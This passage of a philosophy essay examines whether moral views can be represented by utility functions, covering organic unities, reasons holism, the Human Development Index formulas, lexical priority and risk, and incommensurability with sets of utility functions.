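G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody ever sees and mere consciousness each have little value, but that a person's awareness of the object can be very valuable. He treated deserved punishment similarly. Suppose a crime has a value of −10 and the criminal's suffering has a value of −4. If the fit between them is worth 6, the crime with punishment totals −8, which is better than the crime alone, even though the punishment adds a second evil.

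For Moore, a part has the same value wherever it occurs. The suffering is still worth −4, and the extra 6 belongs to the combination. His view therefore resembles a utility function with a fixed term for each factor and an additional term for their interaction.

Whether value is additive also depends on what we count as parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity matters only when, roughly, both wholes and parts can exist independently. For example, we can ask what the population of one island would be worth if the neighbouring island did not exist. It is much less clear what a broken promise would be worth without the people involved, so we have more freedom to choose a value for it that makes the parts' values add up to the value of the whole.

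Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature's own contribution can change from case to case, even from positive to negative. In one of his examples, the fact that something looks red to you is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. In ethics, the pleasure an act would cause usually counts in its favour, but the pleasure a crowd takes in a public execution may count against holding one.

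Utility independence rules out reversals like this, because it requires the ranking of gambles on pleasure to stay the same whatever produces the pleasure. The interactions in Keeney and Raiffa's formula can make a factor more or less important, but they can't turn an improvement in it into a loss. Representing Dancy's view requires a function that doesn't assume utility independence.

Moore's view and Dancy's can still give the same totals. Suppose the crowd's pleasure would be worth 5 in an innocent setting. A follower of Moore can keep the 5 and add −12 for the combination of pleasure and cruelty, for a total of −7. A follower of Dancy can say that the pleasure itself contributes −7. Dietrich and List say their framework can express the difference between atomistic and holistic theories. Its weighing relation compares whole sets of properties, so it doesn't require a separate value for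 each property.

One reply to Dancy is to describe the factors more precisely. Instead of "pleasure", we list "pleasure that doesn't come from cruelty", and instead of "keeping a promise", "keeping a promise that nobody obtained by lying". The new factors may then count the same way everywhere. Dancy objects that this confuses a reason with the conditions that let it count. The coordinator's reason for sending the boat to the one person is that she promised him. The fact that he didn't lie to her allows the promise to count, but it isn't another reason to save him. Verdicts alone can't settle this disagreement, because a description with enough exceptions can fit any set of verdicts.

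The other reply keeps the simple factors and puts the exceptions into the function. Let P be 1 if the coordinator keeps the promise and F be 1 if the person lied to get it, with both 0 otherwise. She can then score an option as

survivors + 2P − 2PF

If a formula values keeping a promise at two lives but subtracts two when the promise was obtained by lying, keeping a promise obtained that way is worth nothing. If it subtracts three instead, keeping such a promise counts against an option. Holism is therefore compatible with a utility function, and even with a short formula if the exceptions follow a pattern.

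The interactions between moral factors may not follow a useful formula. With ten factors that are each either present or absent, a sum needs ten weights. A function that allows every possible interaction needs 1,023 coefficients, and they can be chosen to fit any scores for the 1,024 possible cases. We could not use such a function to score a case we had not already judged. Dancy doubts that morality needs general principles at all, so he would not expect a short list of interactions to be enough. His examples show that a factor's contribution can vary between cases, but not that the variation is too irregular for a useful formula. The familiar exceptions for lying and cruelty suggest that at least some of it is regular.

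### The Human Development Index

The same choices arise in public statistics. The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index since 1990 to compare countries on health, education and income. Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. Since then it has been the geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

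The change can reverse a ranking. Suppose one country scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.65 on everything:

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With the arithmetic mean, raising any score by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the index. With the geometric mean, raising the first country's lowest score from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.063, while raising one of its high scores from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.022. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended this property with the example of a country after an HIV epidemic. He argued that such a country should put more emphasis on health than before, and that the old formula could not reflect this.

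*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated the trade-off between income and life expectancy under the index's new formula, meaning how much extra income per person would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, it was $0.51 a year, so a policy that shortened lives by a year and raised annual income per person by 52 cents would have raised the country's index. In the richest countries, it was about $9,000. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed by a factor of only 460.

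The formula explains these figures. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the range for life expectancy at 20 to 85 years and the range for income per person at $100 to $75,000. The index uses the logarithm of income, because an extra dollar does less for people who already have many. For a country with income y and life expectancy L, the geometric mean values a small change in life expectancy, per year, at

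y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20)

As income falls towards the $100 minimum, the logarithm approaches zero, and so does the value of a year of life. Zimbabwe's income in 2010 was barely above the minimum that the index then used. The arithmetic mean, with the same ranges, would instead value a year at y × ln(750)/65, which is about 10% of income in every country below the maximum. The two formulas give these values for an invented poor country, for Benin and for India:

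| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, arithmetic | Value of a year, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | $500 | 55 | $51 | $23 |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 | $339 |
| India | $10,332 | 72.5 | $1,052 | $913 |

Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and is neither a utility function nor a measure of social welfare. Income expands capabilities much more in a poor country than in a rich one. On this reading, the low figure for Zimbabwe reflects how much a little money can do there, not what a year of life is worth. He also thought critics had exaggerated the effect on Africa, whose average score was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

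In his rejoinder in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) pointed out that Rodríguez had criticised the old index for its trade-offs, so he could not dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant to the new one. Ravallion is right, because any index that combines factors into one number has trade-offs, whether it measures welfare or capabilities, and Rodríguez's case for the geometric mean is a claim about what they should be. But the $0.51 valuation results from combining that mean with a minimum income so close to Zimbabwe's own, so it doesn't show that a geometric mean is always a mistake. Ravallion himself noted that other ranges would have made the valuations less sensitive to the change.

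Education raised the opposite worry. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new index gave extra schooling a value many times its economic return. He recommended Satya Chakravarty's index, which raises each score to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging. With a power of one half, the uneven country in the example above scores 0.815 and the even one 0.806, so the uneven country still scores higher, though by less than on the arithmetic mean. Ravallion's version also dropped the logarithm of income, and Rodríguez complained that Ravallion gave no moral reason for doing so.

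Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, argues that Chakravarty's indices, Ravallion's alternative to the Human Development Index, have more sensible trade-offs than that index but rank countries less sensibly. He traces each fault to particular axioms and shows how to build an index without them. Someone designing a moral function can face the same conflict. They can have firm views about how much of one factor makes up for another and about which whole situations are better, and find that no familiar formula fits both.

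UNDP still uses a geometric mean to combine health, education and income. Within education, it takes the arithmetic mean of two indicators, the average schooling of adults and the schooling that children can expect. The three dimensions are separable in this index, since the trade-off between life expectancy and income is the same whatever the education score. The four indicators are not separable, because the years of life expectancy needed to make up for a lost year of adult schooling depend on how much schooling children can expect.

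The figures for 2025 suggest that the formula hasn't changed since. Open Magazine's *What Does India’s New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) reports a life expectancy of 72.5 years in India, 7.3 years of schooling for adults, 13 expected years for children and an income of $10,332 per person. With these figures, the 2025 formula gives 0.699, close to the published score of 0.700, which is the threshold for "high" human development. An arithmetic mean would give 0.704. The difference between the two means is about five times the rise in the global index in 2025, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts at 0.001.

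The 2026 report also introduced a factor, the relationship between people and nature, without giving it a weight against the other three. UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* (2026) scores 152 countries and territories separately on access to nature, respect for it and protection of it. The average is almost the same for countries with low human development (0.62) and very high human development (0.61). Together the two indices give only what Sen called a dominance ordering, because nobody has said how much human development would make up for a worse relationship with nature.

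## Factors that no amount of another can outweigh

By the rescue station's rates, saving two more people makes up for breaking a promise. Some people think that certain factors have no such rate. For example, they think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to spare any number of others a mild headache. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this obviously true, though Alastair Norcross has argued against it.

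One factor has lexical priority over another if we compare options on it first and use the other only to break ties. John Rawls coined the term, which refers to how dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025) applies the idea to moral requirements. One requirement has priority over another if a single violation of it is worse than any number of violations of the other.

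An absolute prohibition forbids every act of some kind, whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people shouldn't even weigh such acts. In a passage from 1958 that Nelson quotes, she wrote that anyone who treats the judicial execution of the innocent as an open question "shows a corrupt mind". Lexical priority and absolute prohibition differ only when the agent can't avoid every violation. If the coordinator must break either one promise or two, she should break one under a lexical ranking, but an absolute prohibition leaves her no permissible option.

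The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes James Griffin on two similar relations between amounts of value. A trumps B if any amount of A, however small, is more valuable than any amount of B. In a discontinuity, enough of A outranks any amount of B, but a smaller amount of A may not. Suppose each friendship is worth 1 and any quantity of sweets is worth less than 10. Ten friendships then outrank any quantity of sweets, but one friendship may not. If any quantity of sweets were worth less than 1, friendship would trump sweets. In both cases, both goods can be measured on one ordinary scale.

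Trumping applies only when some of A alone is compared with some of B alone, whereas lexical priority also applies to options that contain both. Suppose friendship trumps sweets, but a hundredth friendship adds only 0.01 in value. Someone with ninety-nine friends could then prefer a large supply of sweets to one more friend, which lexical priority rules out.

Mill's claim about higher pleasures concerns goods, so it doesn't directly forbid any act. He thought one pleasure was more desirable than another if nearly everyone who had experienced both preferred it. On the standard reading, he thought any amount of intellectual pleasure was better than any amount of bodily pleasure. Huemer (2010) notes in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that some scholars question this reading. If Mill meant only that enough intellectual pleasure outweighs any amount of bodily pleasure, he believed in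 a discontinuity.

### Debreu's proof

A lexical ranking can be complete and transitive, which guarantees a utility function when there are finitely many options. That guarantee fails when both factors vary continuously. Vassar College's *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory* refers students to Gérard Debreu's proof of this in a footnote to a 1954 paper.

Suppose the coordinator ranks plans by how many hours of pain they prevent, and uses the money they save only to break ties. Write each plan as (x, y), where x is the pain prevented and y is the money saved, and let each factor take any value from 0 to 1. Now suppose that some function u gives every plan a real number, with higher numbers for plans she ranks higher.

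1. For each x, the plan (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). The numbers between them form an interval.
2. If x′ is greater than x, the worst plan that prevents x′ hours of pain is still better than the best plan that prevents x hours. So u(x′, 0) is greater than u(x, 1), and the interval for x′ lies entirely above the interval for x.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Choose one from each. The intervals don't overlap, so each level of x gets a different rational number.
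4. We can arrange all the rational numbers in a numbered list, so we could also list every level of x. But Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every real number between 0 and 1. So u doesn't exist.

The coordinator can still compare any two plans. She lacks a utility function only because the real numbers can't contain a separate interval for every level of pain.

Most of the factors to which philosophers give lexical priority don't have this problem, because we count them in whole numbers. Let n be the number of violations and w the amount of welfare, which is never negative. The function

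−n + w/(1 + w)

ranks options by violations first and welfare second. The fraction grows with w but never reaches 1, so no gain in welfare can make up for one more violation. With no violations and no welfare, the score is 0. With one violation and a million units of welfare, it is still slightly below 0.

A similar function exists whenever we can list the levels of the first factor. We give the first level on the list an interval of length 1/2, the next an interval of length 1/4, and so on, placing the intervals for better levels higher. They fit because their lengths add up to at most 1. Debreu's result therefore rules out a utility function for some lexical rankings, but not for a typical rule against killing or breaking promises, at least when the outcomes are certain.

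### Priority over a risk

Under risk, the function above no longer gives priority to avoiding violations. Raising welfare from 0 to 9 adds 0.9 to the score, while an 80% chance of a violation subtracts only 0.8, so taking the risk gives a higher score. If we subtract 1,000 for each violation instead of 1, the ranking of guaranteed outcomes stays the same, but no gain in welfare can justify a risk of violation above one in a thousand. How a person ranks guaranteed outcomes therefore doesn't determine how much risk she should accept.

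She might instead say that avoiding any chance of a violation comes first. This breaks the continuity axiom. Let A be an outcome in which nobody suffers, B one in which somebody has a headache, and C one in which an innocent person dies. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But she thinks any gamble with a chance of C is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore doesn't apply to her ranking.

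A utility function can represent such a view by giving a violation infinite negative utility, as *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (Colyvan, Cox and Steele, 2010) does for absolute prohibitions. But 1% and 99% of minus infinity are both minus infinity, so the function can't distinguish a small chance of a violation from a large one.

Martin Smith describes a patient who will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but their risks of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But if a death has infinite negative utility, giving any of the drugs has the same expected utility as leaving the patient to die, so the doctor would be permitted to do any of these. Colyvan, Cox and Steele also gave infinite positive utility to fulfilling an absolute duty. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for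 Deontologists* that the expected utility of an option is then undefined if it has some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one.

### Two numbers instead of one

Melvin Hausner worked out a better method in 1954. Each outcome gets a vector, which is a list with one number for each level of priority. A death might be (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). We calculate the expected value of each number, compare options on the first, and use the second only to break ties. The three drugs then score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so we choose the safest. Vectors like these can represent any ranking of gambles that satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity.

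The drawback is that any chance of a violation, however small, now decides the choice. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy carries a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so Martin Smith points out that staying at home ranks higher. It would still rank higher if the drive could cure a billion headaches. Since two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk of death, headaches would hardly ever affect the choice.

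Giving priority to a good has the same effect. Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would be a change for the worse even if it brought a great net benefit. Huemer replies that artistic training gives almost anyone some chance of producing a masterpiece. If any such chance takes priority, donors should give everything to art schools and nothing to people whose lives are barely worth living.

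One repair is to ignore risks below some very low threshold, as Chad Lee-Stronach proposed in 2018. But we can divide a risk into smaller ones. Martin Smith imagines taking a painkiller for a friend from an enormous pile that contains ten poisoned pills. The chance of picking one of the ten may be above the threshold, while the chance of picking any particular one is below it. If we treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, we can ignore them all. If we do the same with the harmless pills, we ignore every possible outcome.

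Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes, but picking a poisoned pill at random from the pile would not, however finely we divide the outcomes. This solves the problem of division, but it means we can never ignore a single poisoned pill, even in a pile of a trillion. With the vectors for deaths and headaches, you could drive to the pharmacy but not give your friend a pill from the pile, even though the drive would be far more likely to kill someone.

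### Jackson and Smith's argument

Absolutists could instead apply a prohibition only when the chance of violating it is high enough. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, finds it very implausible that a 1% chance of a violation should stop someone from saving many lives. He suggests that someone who knowingly kills an innocent person sets her will against a basic good, while someone who takes a small risk of killing one does not.

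Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such thresholds lead to inconsistent verdicts. They criticize theories that forbid a kind of act whatever the alternatives are. Utilitarianism is not one of these theories. It never permits an act that produces less utility than an alternative, but whether it forbids an act depends on what the alternatives are.

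The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells an example in which two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You ought to shoot a skier who means to kill, but you must never shoot one who doesn't know he will set off an avalanche. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

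Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either of them, because 8% is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so you may not shoot both. The absolutist might answer that we should judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you could kill both skiers with one bullet, which would be a single act with a 15% risk. The absolutist would have to say that you may kill them with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

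Huemer generalizes this into the principle that two rights don't make a wrong. If it is permissible to do A whether or not you do B, and permissible to do B whether or not you do A, then it is permissible to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where one act is permissible only without the other. For example, if cutting either the red or the blue wire defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, you may cut the red wire only if you leave the blue one alone.

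An absolutist might say that the shots are like the wires, so shooting one skier makes it wrong to shoot the other. Huemer replies that adding up risks this way would rule out nearly any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials will almost certainly convict somebody innocent. If each person instead counts only her own past risks, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty at her next trial, while a new juror needs only 95%.

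*A threshold for each person.* Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008) that prohibitions protect individuals, not groups. On their view, you may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because neither has more than an 8% chance of being an innocent victim. The inconsistency returns if several acts threaten the same person. Huemer also objects that this view allows an agent to spread risks across enormous numbers of people. He imagines a soldier who can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. The soldier could instead have a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk, so a 10% threshold forbids the shooting but can permit the bombing. Aboodi and colleagues could add a limit on the total number of victims,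 but they would then be adding up risks to different people, which their reply was meant to avoid.

*One choice at a time.* Critics also ask why the threshold should be 10% rather than 9%. Tarsney derives one from a rule called stochastic dominance. It forbids choosing an option if some alternative has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of choiceworthiness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. From best to worst, the outcomes are keeping a promise, going to the game without having promised, painting without having promised, and breaking a promise. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, the options compare as follows:

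| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |
| Going to the game without having promised | 50% | 50% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 50% |
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |

So you must paint. If the chance that you promised is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching the second level and painting has a 49% chance, so the rule no longer forbids the game. This threshold isn't arbitrary, but it is far too lenient for serious wrongs, since it would let a judge punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney answers that the rule is only a minimum and that absolutists may add stricter ones.

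To handle the skiers case, Tarsney proposes applying the threshold only to single choices. Whether a combination of choices is right or wrong, if it can be either, depends on the verdicts on the individual choices and on the logic of obligation, not on the total risk. So if you ought to shoot each skier, you ought to shoot both. If you could shoot them separately, you still make two choices when you kill both with one bullet. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you make one choice, and it is wrong because of the 15% risk. Whether you may kill both with one bullet therefore depends on whether you could have shot only one of them, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

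He thinks any absolutist who accepts some risk will face a similar problem. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. It seems she may do this a thousand times, with different people each time, and may do it all at once by pressing one button. If she may press the button when she expects about ten innocent people to die, it would be strange to forbid it merely because she knew that exactly ten would die. But she would then be killing ten people to save 10,000, which absolutists forbid.

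### Consistent theories and their costs

Absolutism doesn't always rely on a fixed threshold. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach uses Dietrich and List's framework to show that both vectors and a utility function that puts an upper limit on the value of doing good can avoid inconsistent verdicts. If saving lives has a value of at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, then an act certain to kill an innocent person is never permissible, but an act with just under a 10% risk of doing so can be.

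The upper limit also creates problems. Saving one more person adds less value as the number already saved grows, although that person's life matters as much to her as other people's lives matter to them. The limit also leads to extreme caution. On the function w/(1 + w), a guaranteed 99 units of welfare score 0.99, which is better than a 98% chance of any amount, however large, and a 2% chance of nothing, because that gamble can score no more than 0.98.

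Lee-Stronach argues that both methods express the familiar idea that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. On this view, happiness produced by torturing a child has little or no moral value. That gives absolutists a reason to discount benefits obtained by wrongdoing, but it doesn't explain why saving another life should be worth less when nobody has been wronged.

Huemer prefers to give every factor a finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the factor applies. If killing an innocent person is as bad as losing a hundred lives, shooting a skier who has an 8% chance of being innocent counts as losing eight lives. It saves ten, so you may shoot him. Shooting both skiers counts as losing sixteen lives and saves twenty, so you may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. But anyone who accepts these weights must also accept killing one innocent person to save more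 than a hundred others.

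## Incommensurable factors and sets of utility functions

Huemer's method needs an exact weight for every factor, such as a hundred lives for killing one innocent person. Many people can't give exact weights, and some philosophers think none exist. Suppose the rescue staff no longer value keeping a promise at exactly two lives, but at between one and six, and think no exact figure in that range is the right one. Saving the five scores 5, and saving the one person and keeping the promise scores between 2 and 7. The staff think neither option is better, but they don't think the two are equally good.

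Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incomparable" more narrowly, for options between which no positive relation of value holds. "Better than", "worse than" and "equally good" are positive relations because they describe how two things are related, while "not better than" only describes how they are not. If these three are the only positive relations, every incommensurable pair is also incomparable. If there is a fourth, we can still compare some incommensurable options. Some writers also use "incommensurable" for trumping and similar kinds of priority, but these are compatible with a complete ranking.

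### The small-improvement argument

In an example that the philosopher Joseph Raz published in 1986, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives the general form of the argument that Raz and others built on such cases. With an extra $1,000 of salary as the improvement, it runs:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
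2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. As with the sixth survivor on the larger rock, assigning numbers to the options can't capture these judgements, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If moral betterness relates even one trio of options in this way, no single function can represent it.

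A function for permissible choices would fail too. Suppose we may choose any option that isn't worse than an available alternative. Then both original careers are permissible when they are the only options. If we add the improved legal career, the original legal career becomes impermissible, but the musical one stays permissible. This violates Brown's dominance condition, which any single ranking satisfies.

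A large enough improvement can still determine which option is better. If there were six people on the larger rock, saving them would score 6, which is within the range for keeping the promise. If there were eight, saving them would be better for any value of the promise between one and six lives.

### Ignorance

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we can't tell. If all apparent incommensurability comes from ignorance, a single complete utility function may exist even though nobody knows what it is.

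Chang replies with a case where there seems to be nothing left to find out. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that one of the original drinks tastes better to her without her being able to know it. Someone who explains such cases by ignorance could accept this about taste but point out that people don't have the same authority about careers or moral questions.

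Chang therefore gives a version that doesn't depend on judging a particular pair. Suppose we raise the legal salary a dollar at a time, from a level that makes the legal career worse than the musical one to a level that makes it better. If a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary the legal career must be neither worse nor better. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

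Defenders of the ignorance view will say that one dollar does make the difference at some unknown point. That is consistent, but they still have to explain why people who have studied both options carefully so often conclude that neither is better, rather than that they don't know which is better.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz thought the two careers were incomparable. He also thought some relationships depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. Someone offered a large sum to leave her spouse for a month may be indignant, and Raz thought that believing companionship and money are incomparable is part of being capable of companionship. He didn't think companionship is better than money, because then everyone who chose money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on whether a person takes part in a social convention such as marriage.

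A more general objection is that if two options are incomparable, nothing seems to justify choosing either. Amartya Sen answers that a choice is justified if it is no worse than any alternative. Raz adds that there can be good reasons for both options, and that either set of reasons is enough. On his view, morality may have an incomplete ranking, but it doesn't have a single utility function.

Chang agrees that the three usual relations can all fail to hold, but denies that the options must then be incomparable. In her "chaining argument", she compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Suppose neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. A series of imaginary sculptors begins with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are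 comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart must be comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Since none of the usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls being "on a par".

She limits the argument to cases where we can balance one respect against another. Suppose we refuse to compare different people's wellbeing, and call one outcome better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 makes it better than the first, so a small change can make an incomparable pair comparable. The chaining argument therefore applies to the rescue staff, who accept a rough trade-off between lives and promises, but not to people who accept none.

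Critics point out that the argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which the same kind of steps lead to the conclusion that one grain of sand is a heap. Chang replies that being comparable, unlike being a heap, doesn't seem to come in degrees, though she allows that this may not be decisive.

A single utility function can't represent parity, because options on a par can have neither equal numbers nor unequal ones. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, one option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may reasonably prefer either. His account allows several permissible rankings, and one option is better than another only if it ranks higher in all of them.

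### Vagueness

John Broome thinks these cases arise because "better than" is vague, like "bald". On the account of vagueness he uses, a vague word has several acceptable precise meanings, or sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On each sharpening of "better than", either one career is better or the two are equally good, but which of these holds varies between sharpenings. The small-improvement argument then fails because its premises are not all definitely true.

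Broome originally supported this view with what he called the collapsing principle. It implies that if Y is definitely not better than X, then X is definitely better than Y, unless X is also definitely not better than Y. Suppose a range of legal careers is truly incommensurable with the musical one, and the top of the range is vague. At that edge, the musical career is definitely not better, but it is unclear whether the legal career is. The principle implies that the legal career is definitely better, which contradicts the assumption that this is unclear. Broome concluded that vagueness and true incommensurability cannot coexist.

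Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. In his example, the only thing that matters in choosing a holiday destination is whether the country is large. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, so France must definitely be large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Broome accepts that the example shows the principle is not universally true. He still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, because Elson's example is so contrived, but he now relies mainly on an argument about repeated choices.

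Chang objects that hard choices don't feel like borderline cases. We can decide to call a borderline bald man bald and no serious question remains, but if we decided to call the legal career better, we would still want to know whether it was the one to choose. Broome can answer that "better" works the same way as "bald", and that the question matters more here because so much depends on the word "better".

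If Broome is right, morality definitely has a complete ranking, because every way of making "better than" precise gives one. But no particular ranking is definitely the correct one. It would then be true that a single utility function exists, although nobody could ever find it.

### An argument from language

In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue that the way comparative words work makes incommensurability impossible. They say that if two things can each be compared with themselves in some respect, one is at least as good as the other in that respect. This would apply to "better" just as it does to "taller". They argue that we need this principle to explain why many everyday inferences are valid, and that denying it has absurd consequences.

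Some of their arguments use Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. This principle conflicts with Raz's example if the extra $1,000 is just enough to turn a legal career that isn't good into one that is. If the musical career is good, it is better than the original legal career. If it isn't good, the improved legal career is better than it. Either way, one of Raz's judgements is false. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects the arguments that rely on this principle.

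If Dorr and colleagues are right, "morally better" gives a complete ranking of options, which removes one obstacle to a single utility function. But a point about the word "better" may not settle the moral question. We could define another relation that ranks one option above another only when every reasonable way of weighing lives against promises favours it. The meaning of "better" in English doesn't make that relation complete, and it might be the one that should guide our choices.

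### Representing an incomplete ranking

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed what happens to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem if we drop completeness and keep the other axioms. Instead of one utility function, we get a set of them, U. For any lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u) for every u in U,

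where E(p, u) is the expected utility of p under the function u. So p is better than q if no function in the set gives it a lower expected utility and at least one gives it a higher one. If some functions favour p and others favour q, the two lotteries are unranked.

The theorem holds for any finite list of outcomes and for some infinite ones. It requires a strong form of continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences approach a limit, the first limit must be at least as good as the second.

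The rescue staff's view fits this pattern. It includes a utility function for each value of r from 1 to 6, equal to the number of survivors, plus r if the coordinator keeps the promise. Saving the five is better on the functions where r is below 4 and worse on those where r is above 4, so the staff rank neither rescue above the other.

This set isn't the only one that represents their ranking. The functions with r = 1 and r = 6 would be enough, because all the others are weighted averages of those two. If both give an option a higher expected utility, so does every average. The ranking also determines a largest set, which contains every continuous function that never gives p a lower expected utility than q when p is at least as good as q. We can construct it from any smaller set that represents the ranking by multiplying the functions by non-negative numbers, adding them together, adding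 constants and taking limits. Two sets represent the same ranking exactly when this construction gives the same result for both. Dubra and colleagues call the set unique in this sense.

For someone with an incomplete ranking, the largest set is therefore a better candidate for the canonical representation than any single function. A single function can agree with such a ranking by giving every better lottery a higher expected utility. The mathematician Robert Aumann looked for such functions in 1962, and maximizing one of them never leads to an option that is worse than an available alternative. The functions with r = 3 and r = 5 would both meet this condition for the rescue staff, but each also ranks options that the staff leave unranked, so we can't recover the staff's view from either. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) makes this criticism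 of Aumann's approach.

The functions in the set are not rival candidates for the true moral function. Suppose the staff at another station recognise no trade-offs, and say that one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected number of lives saved or promises kept and is not lower on the other. Their set can contain one function that counts only lives and another that counts only promises. The first gives the same value to saving five people whether or not the coordinator keeps her promise, so someone who maximized it might break the promise without saving anyone else. Evren notes that sets of this kind often include functions that don't increase with every improvement, and gives conditions for a set in which every function does.

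The set also leaves open which options are permissible. Suppose three plans score (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2) on lives and promises. The third plan, a compromise, is not worse than either of the others, so we may choose it under Sen's rule. But if we give at least one factor a positive weight, one of the other plans always scores higher. Tossing a coin between those two plans would also be better than the compromise, with an average of 2.5 on each factor. Evren's method, which selects an option that some function ranks first, would exclude the compromise even if we couldn't choose between the other plans at random.

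The same set of utility functions can fit different accounts of the staff's indecision. If "better" is vague, each function corresponds to one way of making the word precise, and if promises and lives are on a par, each corresponds to a permissible preference. The set also has exact limits, and people who find it unbelievable that a promise is worth exactly two lives may find it equally unbelievable that the acceptable range stops at exactly six lives.

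### Gambles between incommensurable outcomes

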